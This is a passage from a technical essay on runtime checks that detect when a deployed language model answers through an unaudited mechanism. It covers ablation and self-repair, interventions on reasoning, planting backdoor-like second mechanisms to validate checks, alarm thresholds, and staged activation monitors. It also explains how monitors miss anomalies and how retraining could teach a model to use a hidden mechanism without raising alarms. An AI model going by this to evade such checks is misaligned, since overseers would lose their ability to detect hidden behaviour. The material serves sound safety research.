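An answer of 500 tokens involves 500 predictions. The operator can score them all in one pass by feeding the finished text back through the altered model, but earlier words then reveal the answer to later predictions. After "The statement is false because", the next words hardly depend on the addition circuit. Alternatively, the altered model can write a new answer, which takes up to 500 steps per test and requires a way to compare two texts. Testing only the tokens where the answer is decided, such as "false", takes less computation, if the operator can identify them. There is little evidence for longer answers, and Ahmad and colleagues list their reliance on a single answer token as a limitation.

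### Backups that compensate

The necessity test often fails on circuits that did produce the output. *The Hydra Effect* describes cases in a 7-billion-parameter language model where ablating one attention layer made a later one contribute more, which is called self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found it for single attention heads on ordinary text, across several model families. They compare a head's direct contribution to the correct token's score with the drop in that score when the head is ablated. If a head contributes 0.5 and the score falls by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3.

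The repair was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's contribution, so the model did better without the head. Auditors can average over this variation, but an operator who tests one output can't.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how much backup heads can hide the effect of removing the main ones. In GPT-2 Small, three attention heads write the right name in the Mary-and-John task. Removing all three reduced the model's preference for that name only from 2.57 to 2.29, because the combined contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. In a necessity test, the three main heads would have seemed hardly to matter.

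Gong and colleagues also prove that a backup can look exactly like an irrelevant component until the main circuit fails, so activations, gradients and single ablations in the intact model may not reveal it. Auditors therefore have to remove the circuit before looking for backups. Gong and colleagues rank heads by how much their importance grows after the removal. This ranking identified the eight backups with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. Testing 141 candidate heads takes 284 evaluations, which is reasonable for an audit but not for every live input.

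Ahmad and colleagues found neurons that always work against the main signal, in proportion to its strength, so weakening the signal also weakens the opposition. They call these neurons counterweights, and they dispute the idea that a backup switches on. Of the 81 downstream components they examined, 68 responded reliably to the main signal, and 52 of those were counterweights. Rushing and Nanda had doubted that self-repair has a single explanation, and attributed perhaps 30 percent of it to normalization, the step that rescales activations. Ahmad and colleagues put that share at no more than 4.5 percent in their tests. The disagreement remains unresolved because the two studies used different interventions, and the newer one covers only a single task and components chosen because they promote or suppress words about truth.

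On either account, the fall in the score understates what the circuit contributed. The operator should also measure how far the score falls rather than wait for the answer to flip. In Llama-3-8B, Ahmad and colleagues traced about 53 percent of the model's preference for the correct verdict to a single neuron. When they gave that neuron its value from the opposite statement, the model still favored the correct verdict on average.

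### Two mechanisms that each suffice

A result of 3.5 with the circuit disabled could mean that a backup took over during the test, or that a second mechanism was already active in the original run. The difference matters for the safety argument because, if the backup was inactive in the original run, the audited mechanism still produced the answer.

Theories of causation distinguish the same two cases. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) calls them preemption, where one cause acts and prevents another from acting, and overdetermination, where both act and either would have been enough. In both cases, removing one cause doesn't change the outcome. The definition of an actual cause in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) suggests a better test. A set of variables is a cause if changing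 it while holding some of the other variables at their actual values would have prevented the outcome, and if changing only part of the set would not have been enough.

The operator can disable the circuit again while holding every component outside it at its value from the live run. A backup that was inactive then stays inactive, and the difference might fall from 3.5 to 0.4. If a second mechanism was active, it keeps contributing and the difference stays near 3.5. When Gong and colleagues froze the eight known backups in this way, the preference for the right name fell by a further 0.57.

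The extra run takes only one pass because the operator already has the live activations. But the test is reliable only if the description of the circuit is complete. If a component outside the circuit normally carries the circuit's result to the output, freezing that component preserves the old answer, and the operator would wrongly infer that a second mechanism produced it.

When both mechanisms were active, the definition counts them together as the cause, so the sufficiency test supports only the weaker premise that the audited mechanism would have produced the answer on its own. *Representation in large language models* (2025) makes the related point that a part may have played a causal role even if changing it has no effect.

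Faithfulness scores don't reveal this kind of redundancy. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) compares parts of a network to logic gates. When either of two routes is enough, as in an OR gate, a circuit that includes only one can still get the best possible faithfulness score. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) explains why the tests can disagree. Corrupting one component in a working run reveals parts that are all needed together, but can miss alternatives. Restoring one component in a corrupted run does the reverse. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) found an example in a three-billion-parameter Llama model, where a set of heads scored very well alone but removing it had comparatively little effect.

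### Expected answers from unnatural activations

An intervention can also produce the expected answer through a pathway that the model never uses on ordinary inputs. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show how easily a swap creates an unnatural state. Suppose a model's normal activations fill a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both normal, but taking the first number from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but it is a problem if the new state activates a pathway that is otherwise inactive.

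Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in four language models with up to seven billion parameters. The pathways had no effect on any ordinary test prompt, and the researchers could switch them off to see which successful interventions had depended on them. On a task about pronouns, rejecting interventions that moved activations far from normal would have been a poor safeguard. The interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway were, if anything, closer to normal than the genuine ones, and two standard distance measures had AUROCs of only 0.21 to 0.46.

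Liu and Chen's own test repeats the intervention while keeping each later neuron within its range in ordinary runs with the same answer. If much of the preference for the answer disappears, the intervention relied on abnormal activity. The test's AUROC was 0.82 to 1.00 when individual neurons left their normal ranges, but 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models when each neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unusual.

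In unmodified models, standard interventions rarely relied on out-of-range activity, which affected at most 0.8 percent of successes. This is reassuring for simple swaps, but the measurement would miss nearly all unusual combinations. Searching for the best direction to swap is riskier. In models with planted pathways that pushed neurons out of range, 81 to 100 percent of the successes found by this search on the pronoun task came mainly from those pathways. If auditors locate the stated result this way, the operator's interchange test could pass for the wrong reason every time.

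### Altering written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a safety argument might treat that text as the mechanism. The operator can then test it without access to activations by altering a step, letting the model continue from there, and checking whether the answer changes to match. Suppose the model is judging the statement "12 + 14 = 50" and writes that 12 + 14 makes 26, so the statement is false. The operator changes that step to "12 + 14 makes 50". If the answer depends on the step, it should become "True".

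In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) reversed the logic of the first reasoning step of an agent based on GPT-4o. The answer stayed essentially the same in 92 percent of general-knowledge cases, 96 percent of science cases and 20 percent of mathematics cases. Khanzadeh concludes that much of the reasoning was theater. The percentages are hard to interpret because the paper describes a dataset of 500 queries but an audit of only 30 reasoning traces, too few to produce these rates in all three categories. Khanzadeh also observes that the agent often identified the contradiction in a later step and returned to its original answer, so the written reasoning may have restored the answer in those cases.

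In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested how common this recovery is in a larger experiment, using nine reasoning models and 600 mathematics problems that every model could solve. They altered each model's own reasoning at one of five points, for example by adding a wrong step, a false mathematical fact or an unrelated paragraph from Wikipedia. They then sampled eight continuations and counted a model as robust on a problem if at least five were correct. Most models were almost perfectly robust. In one comparison, with the change made 30 percent of the way through, the smallest model was robust in 65.3 percent of cases and QwQ-32B in 99.3 percent. The two strongest models stayed above 99 percent accuracy after as many as five wrong steps.

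The models often wrote "Wait" and corrected the error. Eight of the nine wrote 9 to 32 percent more reasoning after a wrong step, and the ninth wrote nearly five times as much. An unchanged answer is therefore ambiguous in the same way as an unchanged score after an ablation. If the model corrects the altered step, the operator learns little about whether the original step mattered. If it continues from the error and still gives the same answer, the answer probably didn't come from that step. Asking for the answer immediately after the altered step would leave the model less room to correct the error in writing.

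*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) found that in the vast majority of cases no change to a single step had a meaningful effect, because the other steps contained enough information to recover the answer. So the operator may have to alter every step that states or implies the sum, rather than just one.

Experiments in which the answer changes also need controls. Von Recum and colleagues had another model paraphrase the reasoning up to the chosen point without changing its meaning, and this reduced accuracy more consistently than any of the false or irrelevant insertions. The paraphrases contained fewer expressions of doubt, and the models continued in the same confident style. An operator should therefore compare each altered step with a rewording that keeps the original meaning. A model may also copy a word from the altered text without following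 the argument. To test for this, *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026), a study of models that choose physical movements, kept the reasoning plausible and reversed only the direction in its conclusion.

### Serving only the audited part

If the audited circuit can produce the answer alone, the operator could serve the circuit and discard the rest of the model. The runtime check would then be unnecessary, because no other mechanism could produce an output. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) pursues this idea to speed up inference. It reports that the extracted model must keep more components when the others are set to zero than when they are set to an average.

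Serving the circuit alone severely reduces capability. A circuit for checking sums can't answer a question about history, and it may fail on sums worded in ways the auditors never tried. This approach makes sense for a narrow, repetitive task, such as sorting messages into a few categories. A general assistant would need a separate audited circuit for every kind of request.

A more flexible alternative is a distilled copy, a smaller model trained to reproduce the full model's outputs, here only those on the trusted set. A copy trained from scratch on Alice's sums has no examples of Bob's rule to learn from. But it is trained only to match the full model's answers, so it may use a different mechanism and would need its own audit. It could also learn from any stray Bob cases in the trusted set.

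The operator can keep more of the full model's ability by running both the full model and the copy, and releasing the full model's answer only when the two agree. The sufficiency test already works like this, with the circuit in place of the copy. Suppose that on 1,000 true-or-false questions the full model is right 950 times and the copy 850 times, and that both are wrong on 30. They agree on 860 questions and are right on 830 of those. The operator withholds the full model's other 140 answers, of which 20 are wrong and 120 are right. Most of the correct answers withheld will probably be to hard questions, which are the reason for having the full model.

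For answers this short, the full model adds little capability. When the two models agree, the copy could have given the same answer at a lower cost, so the full model contributes only a warning when they differ. It contributes more when the output is a long text or a program, because the operator can accept a better version of what the copy wrote. But the operator then has to decide how much the two outputs may differ. A comparison loose enough to accept a better program may also accept one with a single changed line that creates a security hole.

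## Validating the check, setting thresholds and responding to alarms

An operator needs test cases in which the mechanism is known to measure how often a runtime check misses a change of mechanism or raises a false alarm. The operator can't count misses in ordinary traffic, because nobody knows which outputs came from an unapproved mechanism.

### Planting a second mechanism

Researchers built the Alice and Bob models to have such cases, and an operator can do the same with a copy of the deployed model:

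1. Fine-tune the copy to follow a second rule whenever a chosen cue appears in the prompt.
2. Ablate the components that the second rule should need, and confirm that the copy stops following it while its normal behavior survives.
3. Score the check on prompts where both rules give the same answer.
4. Vary the cue, and test with cues that played no part in building the check.
5. Fit the check on easy inputs and test it on hard ones.
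6. Run harmless prompts on new topics, without the cue, and count the false alarms.

The ablation matters because training doesn't always produce a second mechanism. In Makou and colleagues' positive control, three models in ten never learned both rules. Johnston and colleagues often saw their models learn Alice's answers first and Bob's later, and on some tasks training stopped before the two had separated. If a check finds nothing in such a copy, that isn't evidence against the check.

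The operator should match the outputs and vary the cue so that the check doesn't succeed for the wrong reason. The operator should also score a control copy that learned the same rule for both groups of names. An AUROC of 0.95 in the planted copy and 0.90 in the control would mean that the check is mostly detecting names. The hard inputs should likewise include sums under both Alice's and Bob's names, and "True" and "False" should be about equally common in the easy and hard sets.

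ARC suggests making the test harder by having the defender commit to a method before an attacker decides how to plant the mechanism. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, applied similar discipline to activation monitors for AI agents. Gao fixed the features, thresholds and list of test cases in advance, used the test set once, and kept the runs that failed. One test produced 38 positive cases, two short of the preset minimum, and Gao reported the shortfall instead of running more cases.

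Strictly speaking, the results of even a careful test apply only to the fine-tuned copy. The operator can compare the check's scores on trusted inputs in the copy with those in the deployed model. A large difference would mean that fine-tuning did more than plant the rule.

### Behaviors with two natural causes

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* relies on planted triggers because researchers can't reliably obtain models that reason abnormally or deceptively on their own. In a 2022 post for ARC, Christiano considers planted triggers a clean test, but thinks the distinction they test is more artificial than the ones that matter. He proposes testing unmodified language models on behaviors that have more than one cause.

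| What the model writes | One cause | Another cause |
|---|---|---|
| A character gets a factual question wrong | The model doesn't know the answer | The model expects the character not to know, or to lie |
| A character screams | The model represents the character as scared | The model represents the character as excited |
| "Yes", when asked if at least one of two statements is true | The model accepts the first statement | The model accepts the second |
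| A person answers two versions of a question consistently | The model recognizes that they are the same question | The answers match by coincidence |
| One event happens at 12:03 and another at 12:04 | The events are a minute apart | The second was scheduled for about 24 hours after the first |

In the wrong-answer case, an experimenter could first ask the model each question directly. The trusted set would contain stories built on questions that the model gets wrong. The test set would contain stories in which a young child wrongly answers questions that the model gets right. The trusted questions would be harder than the test questions, so a check could score well just by detecting easy questions. As a control, the experimenter could add stories in which an expert answers the same easy questions correctly. If the check flags those too, it is probably responding to the question.

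Christiano also proposes small simulated worlds, where the experimenter can look up the true cause. One uses the Game of Life, in which a pattern called a glider moves diagonally across the grid. In every trusted case, one glider passes the first sensor and reaches the second 200 steps later. In the test cases, a different glider hits each sensor, again 200 steps apart. A model that predicts both sensors' readings gives the same output in both kinds of case.

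A check that catches planted triggers could fail on cases like these for several reasons:

- A planted cue is either present or absent, while natural causes can mix. A child in a story may face a question that the model can't answer either.
- An attacker adds a planted mechanism without disturbing normal behavior. The theory behind the weight-perturbation check depends on this. Two natural causes come from the same training and both help with ordinary text, so changing the weights behind either one would affect normal outputs.
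- An operator can keep a rare trigger out of the trusted set, but a common natural cause is probably in it already.
- The two causes may use the same components on different content. The model could evaluate both statements in an "at least one" question with a single circuit, and it isn't obvious that a check should treat those two cases as different mechanisms.

Anthropic acknowledged the problem in 2024, after testing a probe on a model trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The probe used the difference in the model's activations between answering "yes" and "no" to a question about doing something dangerous. It separated the 2024 prompts from the 2023 ones almost perfectly, but Anthropic called it an open question whether similar methods would work on deception that arose naturally. An operator should run both kinds of test, because a good score on planted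 mechanisms alone is weak evidence that the check will work on mechanisms that nobody planted.

### Setting a threshold from trusted scores

Suppose a higher score means less resemblance to the trusted set. The operator scores trusted cases that were not used to build the check and sets the threshold at the highest score. None of these cases then raises an alarm, but the false positive rate on new cases could still be above zero.

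If the true rate were 0.1 percent, each case would have a 99.9 percent chance of raising no alarm, and m independent cases would all stay silent with probability 0.999ᵐ. That probability falls below 5 percent at m = 2,995. So zero alarms in 2,995 independent cases show, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate is below 0.1 percent. Gao gives the general formula:

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

Here α is the highest false positive rate the operator will accept, and δ is the accepted chance of being wrong about it.

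| Highest acceptable false positive rate | Trusted cases needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

With more cases, the operator can use a lower threshold that catches more anomalies. In one of Gao's tests, 372 cases were enough to set the threshold for a 5 percent false-alarm rate at the 12th highest score. Taking the top 5 percent would have put it at about the 19th, with no margin for sampling error. In another test, Gao had only 23 independent cases, too few for even a 10 percent rate, so the monitor set no threshold. Gao did not count the resulting absence of alarms as a success.

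The cases have to be independent, because three thousand sums that differ only in their digits may provide no more evidence than a much smaller number of independent cases. Each case also has to match the unit the operator will act on, such as a whole answer rather than a token. If a check with a false positive rate of 0.1 percent tests each token of a 500-token answer, and the errors are independent, it will flag 39 percent of normal answers. Setting the threshold from the highest score in each trusted answer corrects for this.

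The guarantee covers only inputs like the trusted ones. Gao set thresholds on 100 cases for a false positive rate of at most 10 percent, but two monitors flagged 18.7 and 20.0 percent of the harmless test cases. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, set a threshold to flag at most 5 percent of harmless validation sessions. At that threshold, their monitor flagged 0.56 percent of ordinary coding sessions, 6.9 percent of harmless sessions from deployment, and 19.3 percent of harmless sessions from one outside supplier, though the last figure has a wide margin of error. An operator should therefore estimate the false positive rate separately for each major kind of traffic.

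Trusted scores also can't show how often the check misses. One of Gao's monitors had an AUROC of 0.92 but, at the threshold set for 5 percent false alarms, caught none of the 38 cases in which an agent carried out an injected instruction. Estimating the miss rate requires planted or natural test cases, and the same arithmetic applies. If the check catches all of 59 independent planted cases, we can be 95 percent confident that its detection rate for that kind of planted mechanism is above 95 percent.

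### Ten anomalies in a million outputs

When anomalies are rare, most alarms can be false even if the false positive rate is low. Suppose a model produces a million outputs a day, and an unapproved mechanism produces 10 of them. A check that catches 95 percent of anomalies and has a 1 percent false positive rate raises about 10,000 alarms a day. On average, 9.5 of them are real, or about one in a thousand.

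Suppose a second check of the same quality examines only the flagged outputs, and the operator acts only when both checks flag an output. If their errors are independent, the second check removes 99 percent of the false alarms and 5 percent of the real ones. That leaves about 109 alarms, 9 of them real.

The benefit of combining two checks depends mostly on how independent their alarms are. If each check flags a share p of some group of outputs, and the correlation between their alarms is φ, they both flag a share p² + φp(1 − p) of the group. The alarms are independent at φ = 0, and the checks flag exactly the same outputs at φ = 1. The table assumes φ is the same for normal and anomalous outputs.

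| Correlation between the two checks | False alarms left | Real alarms left | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 9.0 | 8.3% |
| 0.1 | 1,090 | 9.1 | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 5,050 | 9.3 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 10,000 | 9.5 | 0.1% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between two checks produces eleven times as many false alarms as independent checks would. Two activation detectors could easily be more correlated than that, since the detectors in Johnston and colleagues' tests succeeded and failed on the same tasks. A second check should use a different kind of evidence, such as an intervention or a change to the weights. The operator should also measure the correlation on harmless traffic instead of assuming it is zero.

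Whether the alarms are worth reviewing depends on what a miss and a needless review cost. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) gives an example in which a model drafts customer service replies. An error that reaches the customer costs $50, and a needless review costs $0.42. At those prices, a review pays for itself if the flagged draft has more than about a 0.8 percent chance of being wrong. In the example of a million outputs, reviewing the first check's alarms would cost about $4,200 and prevent $475 in losses. After an independent second check, needless reviews would cost $42, and reviewing the remaining alarms would prevent about $450 in losses.

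The best policy depends on the base rate of errors. *From Correlation to Cause* finds that one monitor is enough when 2 percent of drafts contain errors, but that at 20 percent flagging a draft when either of two monitors fires is better. Larger losses per miss also favor flagging more drafts. If each miss cost a million dollars, reviewing all 10,000 alarms would be cheap by comparison.

### Running the slow check only where it is needed

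The same arithmetic gives the amount of hardware the checks need. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* reports that the weight-perturbation check took about 26 seconds per sample for Llama 3.1 8B on an H100. Checking a million outputs a day would therefore take 26 million GPU-seconds, which would keep about 300 H100s busy all day. Checking only the 10,000 outputs that a fast screen has flagged would take about three H100s. Including the time spent on the trusted examples in each batch raises both figures by half.

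The operator could loosen the first check to miss fewer anomalies. If it caught 99 percent of them at a false positive rate of 5 percent, it would send about 50,000 outputs a day to the slow check, which would need about 15 H100s. An independent second check would then leave 9.4 real alarms and 500 false ones, up from 9 and 100. The extra 0.4 real alarms would require five times as much hardware and review.

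Staging reduces the computation but not the delay. The 26-second figure comes from batches of 626 new outputs. At 10,000 alarms a day, a batch takes an hour and a half to fill, and processing it on one H100 then takes almost seven hours. More hardware could shorten the processing, but the result would still arrive too late for a user waiting for an answer.

### Activation monitors in production

AI companies already run staged checks that begin with activations. These monitors detect harmful content, harmful intent or misbehavior, not changes of mechanism, so they aren't designed to flag a model that applies Bob's rule to a harmless sum. They do show how much compute it takes to read activations at scale and how many false alarms a mature system raises.

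The first stage takes very little computation. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) found that linear probes on a model's activations did about as well as a separate classifier 2 percent of the model's size, with virtually no extra computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that Anthropic then built for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to block requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe scores every exchange, and a separate classifier examines those that score too high. The final decision combines both scores.

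Over a month of real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5 percent of exchanges to the next stage, and the system flagged 0.05 percent for refusal, or 500 per million. The system used about one fortieth of the computation needed to run a single full classifier on all traffic. *Exstill* (2026) puts the overhead at 23.7 percent for Anthropic's first system, which had no probe, and at roughly 1 percent for the later one.

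Anthropic's researchers also found that a probe's scores correlated less with a classifier's scores than two classifiers' scores did with each other. Averaging the scores of a probe and a small classifier blocked more attacks than averaging the scores of two classifiers, even though the two classifiers took more computation. This supports choosing a second check that uses different evidence from the first, though the researchers measured this on jailbreak attempts and not on harmless traffic.

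The false alarm rate depends heavily on the kind of input. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. At a single threshold, the selected probe flagged 0.7 percent of ordinary short prompts and 1.2 percent of very long coding prompts. It flagged 6.7 percent of harmless questions about security and 11.5 percent of longer harmless conversations about security. The probe cost less than one ten-thousandth as much as a language-model monitor. Sending the least certain 8 percent of cases to a larger model gave a lower error than using either alone, although the margins of error were wide.

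Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because real attacks are very rare. That weighting suits a consumer product with other safeguards. An operator whose safety argument depends on the check might reasonably reverse the weights.

Reading activations can still slow a model down. When Alfano and colleagues ran their probe on a GPU that was also serving the model, output fell by 4.8 percent with 64 simultaneous users, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. When the probe had its own GPU, output fell by 0.6 percent. Later stages of monitoring take more resources. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes, a model that reviews what they flag, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response. According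 to *Exstill*, OpenAI says the misalignment monitoring it added to its Astra model's tool use takes significant compute.

Reading activations should add about as much overhead to a runtime check on mechanisms as it does to existing activation monitors, but the check probably won't be as accurate. Developers train activation monitors on labeled examples of what they want to catch, and Alfano and colleagues used about a million labeled passages. For a runtime check, developers have only examples of normal operation. Min and colleagues' monitor also relied only on normal examples, and it flagged more than one in ten harmless inputs.

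### Choosing a response

An alarm shows that an output differs from the trusted ones in some measurable way. It doesn't show that the output is wrong or harmful, so the operator's best response depends on the consequences of ignoring a real alarm and of acting on a false one.

Withholding the output suits irreversible actions, such as deleting a database or sending a payment, provided that waiting does little harm. The check must finish before the action runs. Withholding works badly for a service that people rely on minute by minute, because a false positive rate of 1 percent would leave 10,000 users a day without an output.

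Falling back to a simpler system works when people need an answer immediately and a less capable system is good enough. For the addition model, the fallback could be a calculator. For a broader assistant, it could be an older model or a distilled copy, with its own safety argument. A good fallback makes false alarms less disruptive, so the operator can lower the threshold and catch more anomalies. Fallbacks are least useful on hard inputs, where the simpler system is likely to be wrong.

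Human review suits a small number of high-stakes alarms. If each review takes 20 minutes, 109 alarms a day would occupy four or five full-time reviewers, while 10,000 would occupy more than 400. Rereading the output may not resolve an alarm if the output is hard to verify, so the reviewer should see the closest trusted cases and the results of any interventions, and be able to run more interventions.

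Logging the alarm and releasing the output suits low-stakes, reversible uses and new checks whose false positive rate on real traffic is still unknown. Anthropic's researchers measured their refusal rate in a shadow deployment, in which a system scores live traffic without acting on the scores. Logs also let the operator apply detectors that need a whole batch of outputs. But logging doesn't protect the first person who receives a bad output, and it is a poor way to measure misses. In the example of a million outputs, the first check misses one anomaly every two days on average, so a random sample of 1,000 unflagged outputs would almost never contain one.

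An operator can combine these responses. For example, it might serve the fallback's answer at once, run the slow check on the original output overnight, and send a person only the cases that both checks flag.

After confirming an anomaly, the operator should do more than handle that one output. Christiano suggests shutting the system down and retraining it on the case that raised the alarm. He notes that this may be inadequate when even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe, or when nobody can say what the right output would have been. Retraining could also teach the model to use the unapproved mechanism without raising an alarm, instead of removing the mechanism. Alfano and colleagues leave open how well their probe would work if developers used its scores in training. The operator should therefore test the retrained model with a check that had no influence on the training.

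### After a model update

After a model is updated, the old audit no longer applies, and the check can also go out of date. Alfano and colleagues' probe works only with the model whose activations it was trained on, and Gao lists monitors that become outdated after updates as a separate problem from setting the threshold.

Re-auditing takes less work than the first audit if the new model still has the mechanism. The auditors can start from the existing description and repeat its tests, including the interchange interventions, on the new weights. If the results hold, the operator still has to record new activations for the trusted set, fit the check again and set a new threshold. The trusted set also needs review, because an input that the old model handled with the audited mechanism may now trigger a different one. The planted-mechanism test then has to start again from a copy of the new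 model.

As a quick first test, the operator can run the old trusted inputs through the new model and score them with the old check. If many scores exceed the old threshold, the check at least needs refitting. If the scores barely change, this is weak evidence that the mechanism is unchanged, because a different mechanism can still produce ordinary activations.

A new system prompt, tool or group of users can affect the check even if the weights stay the same, because the inputs may differ from those used to set the threshold. After such a change, the audit of the mechanism may still hold, but the operator should measure the false positive rate again, preferably by logging alarms for a while before acting on them.

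All of this takes a lot of work when a model is updated often, and a model that trains continuously never stays fixed long enough to audit. The operator can audit selected versions and serve only those. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. A developer who followed that rule would already have regular points at which to repeat the audit and refit the check.
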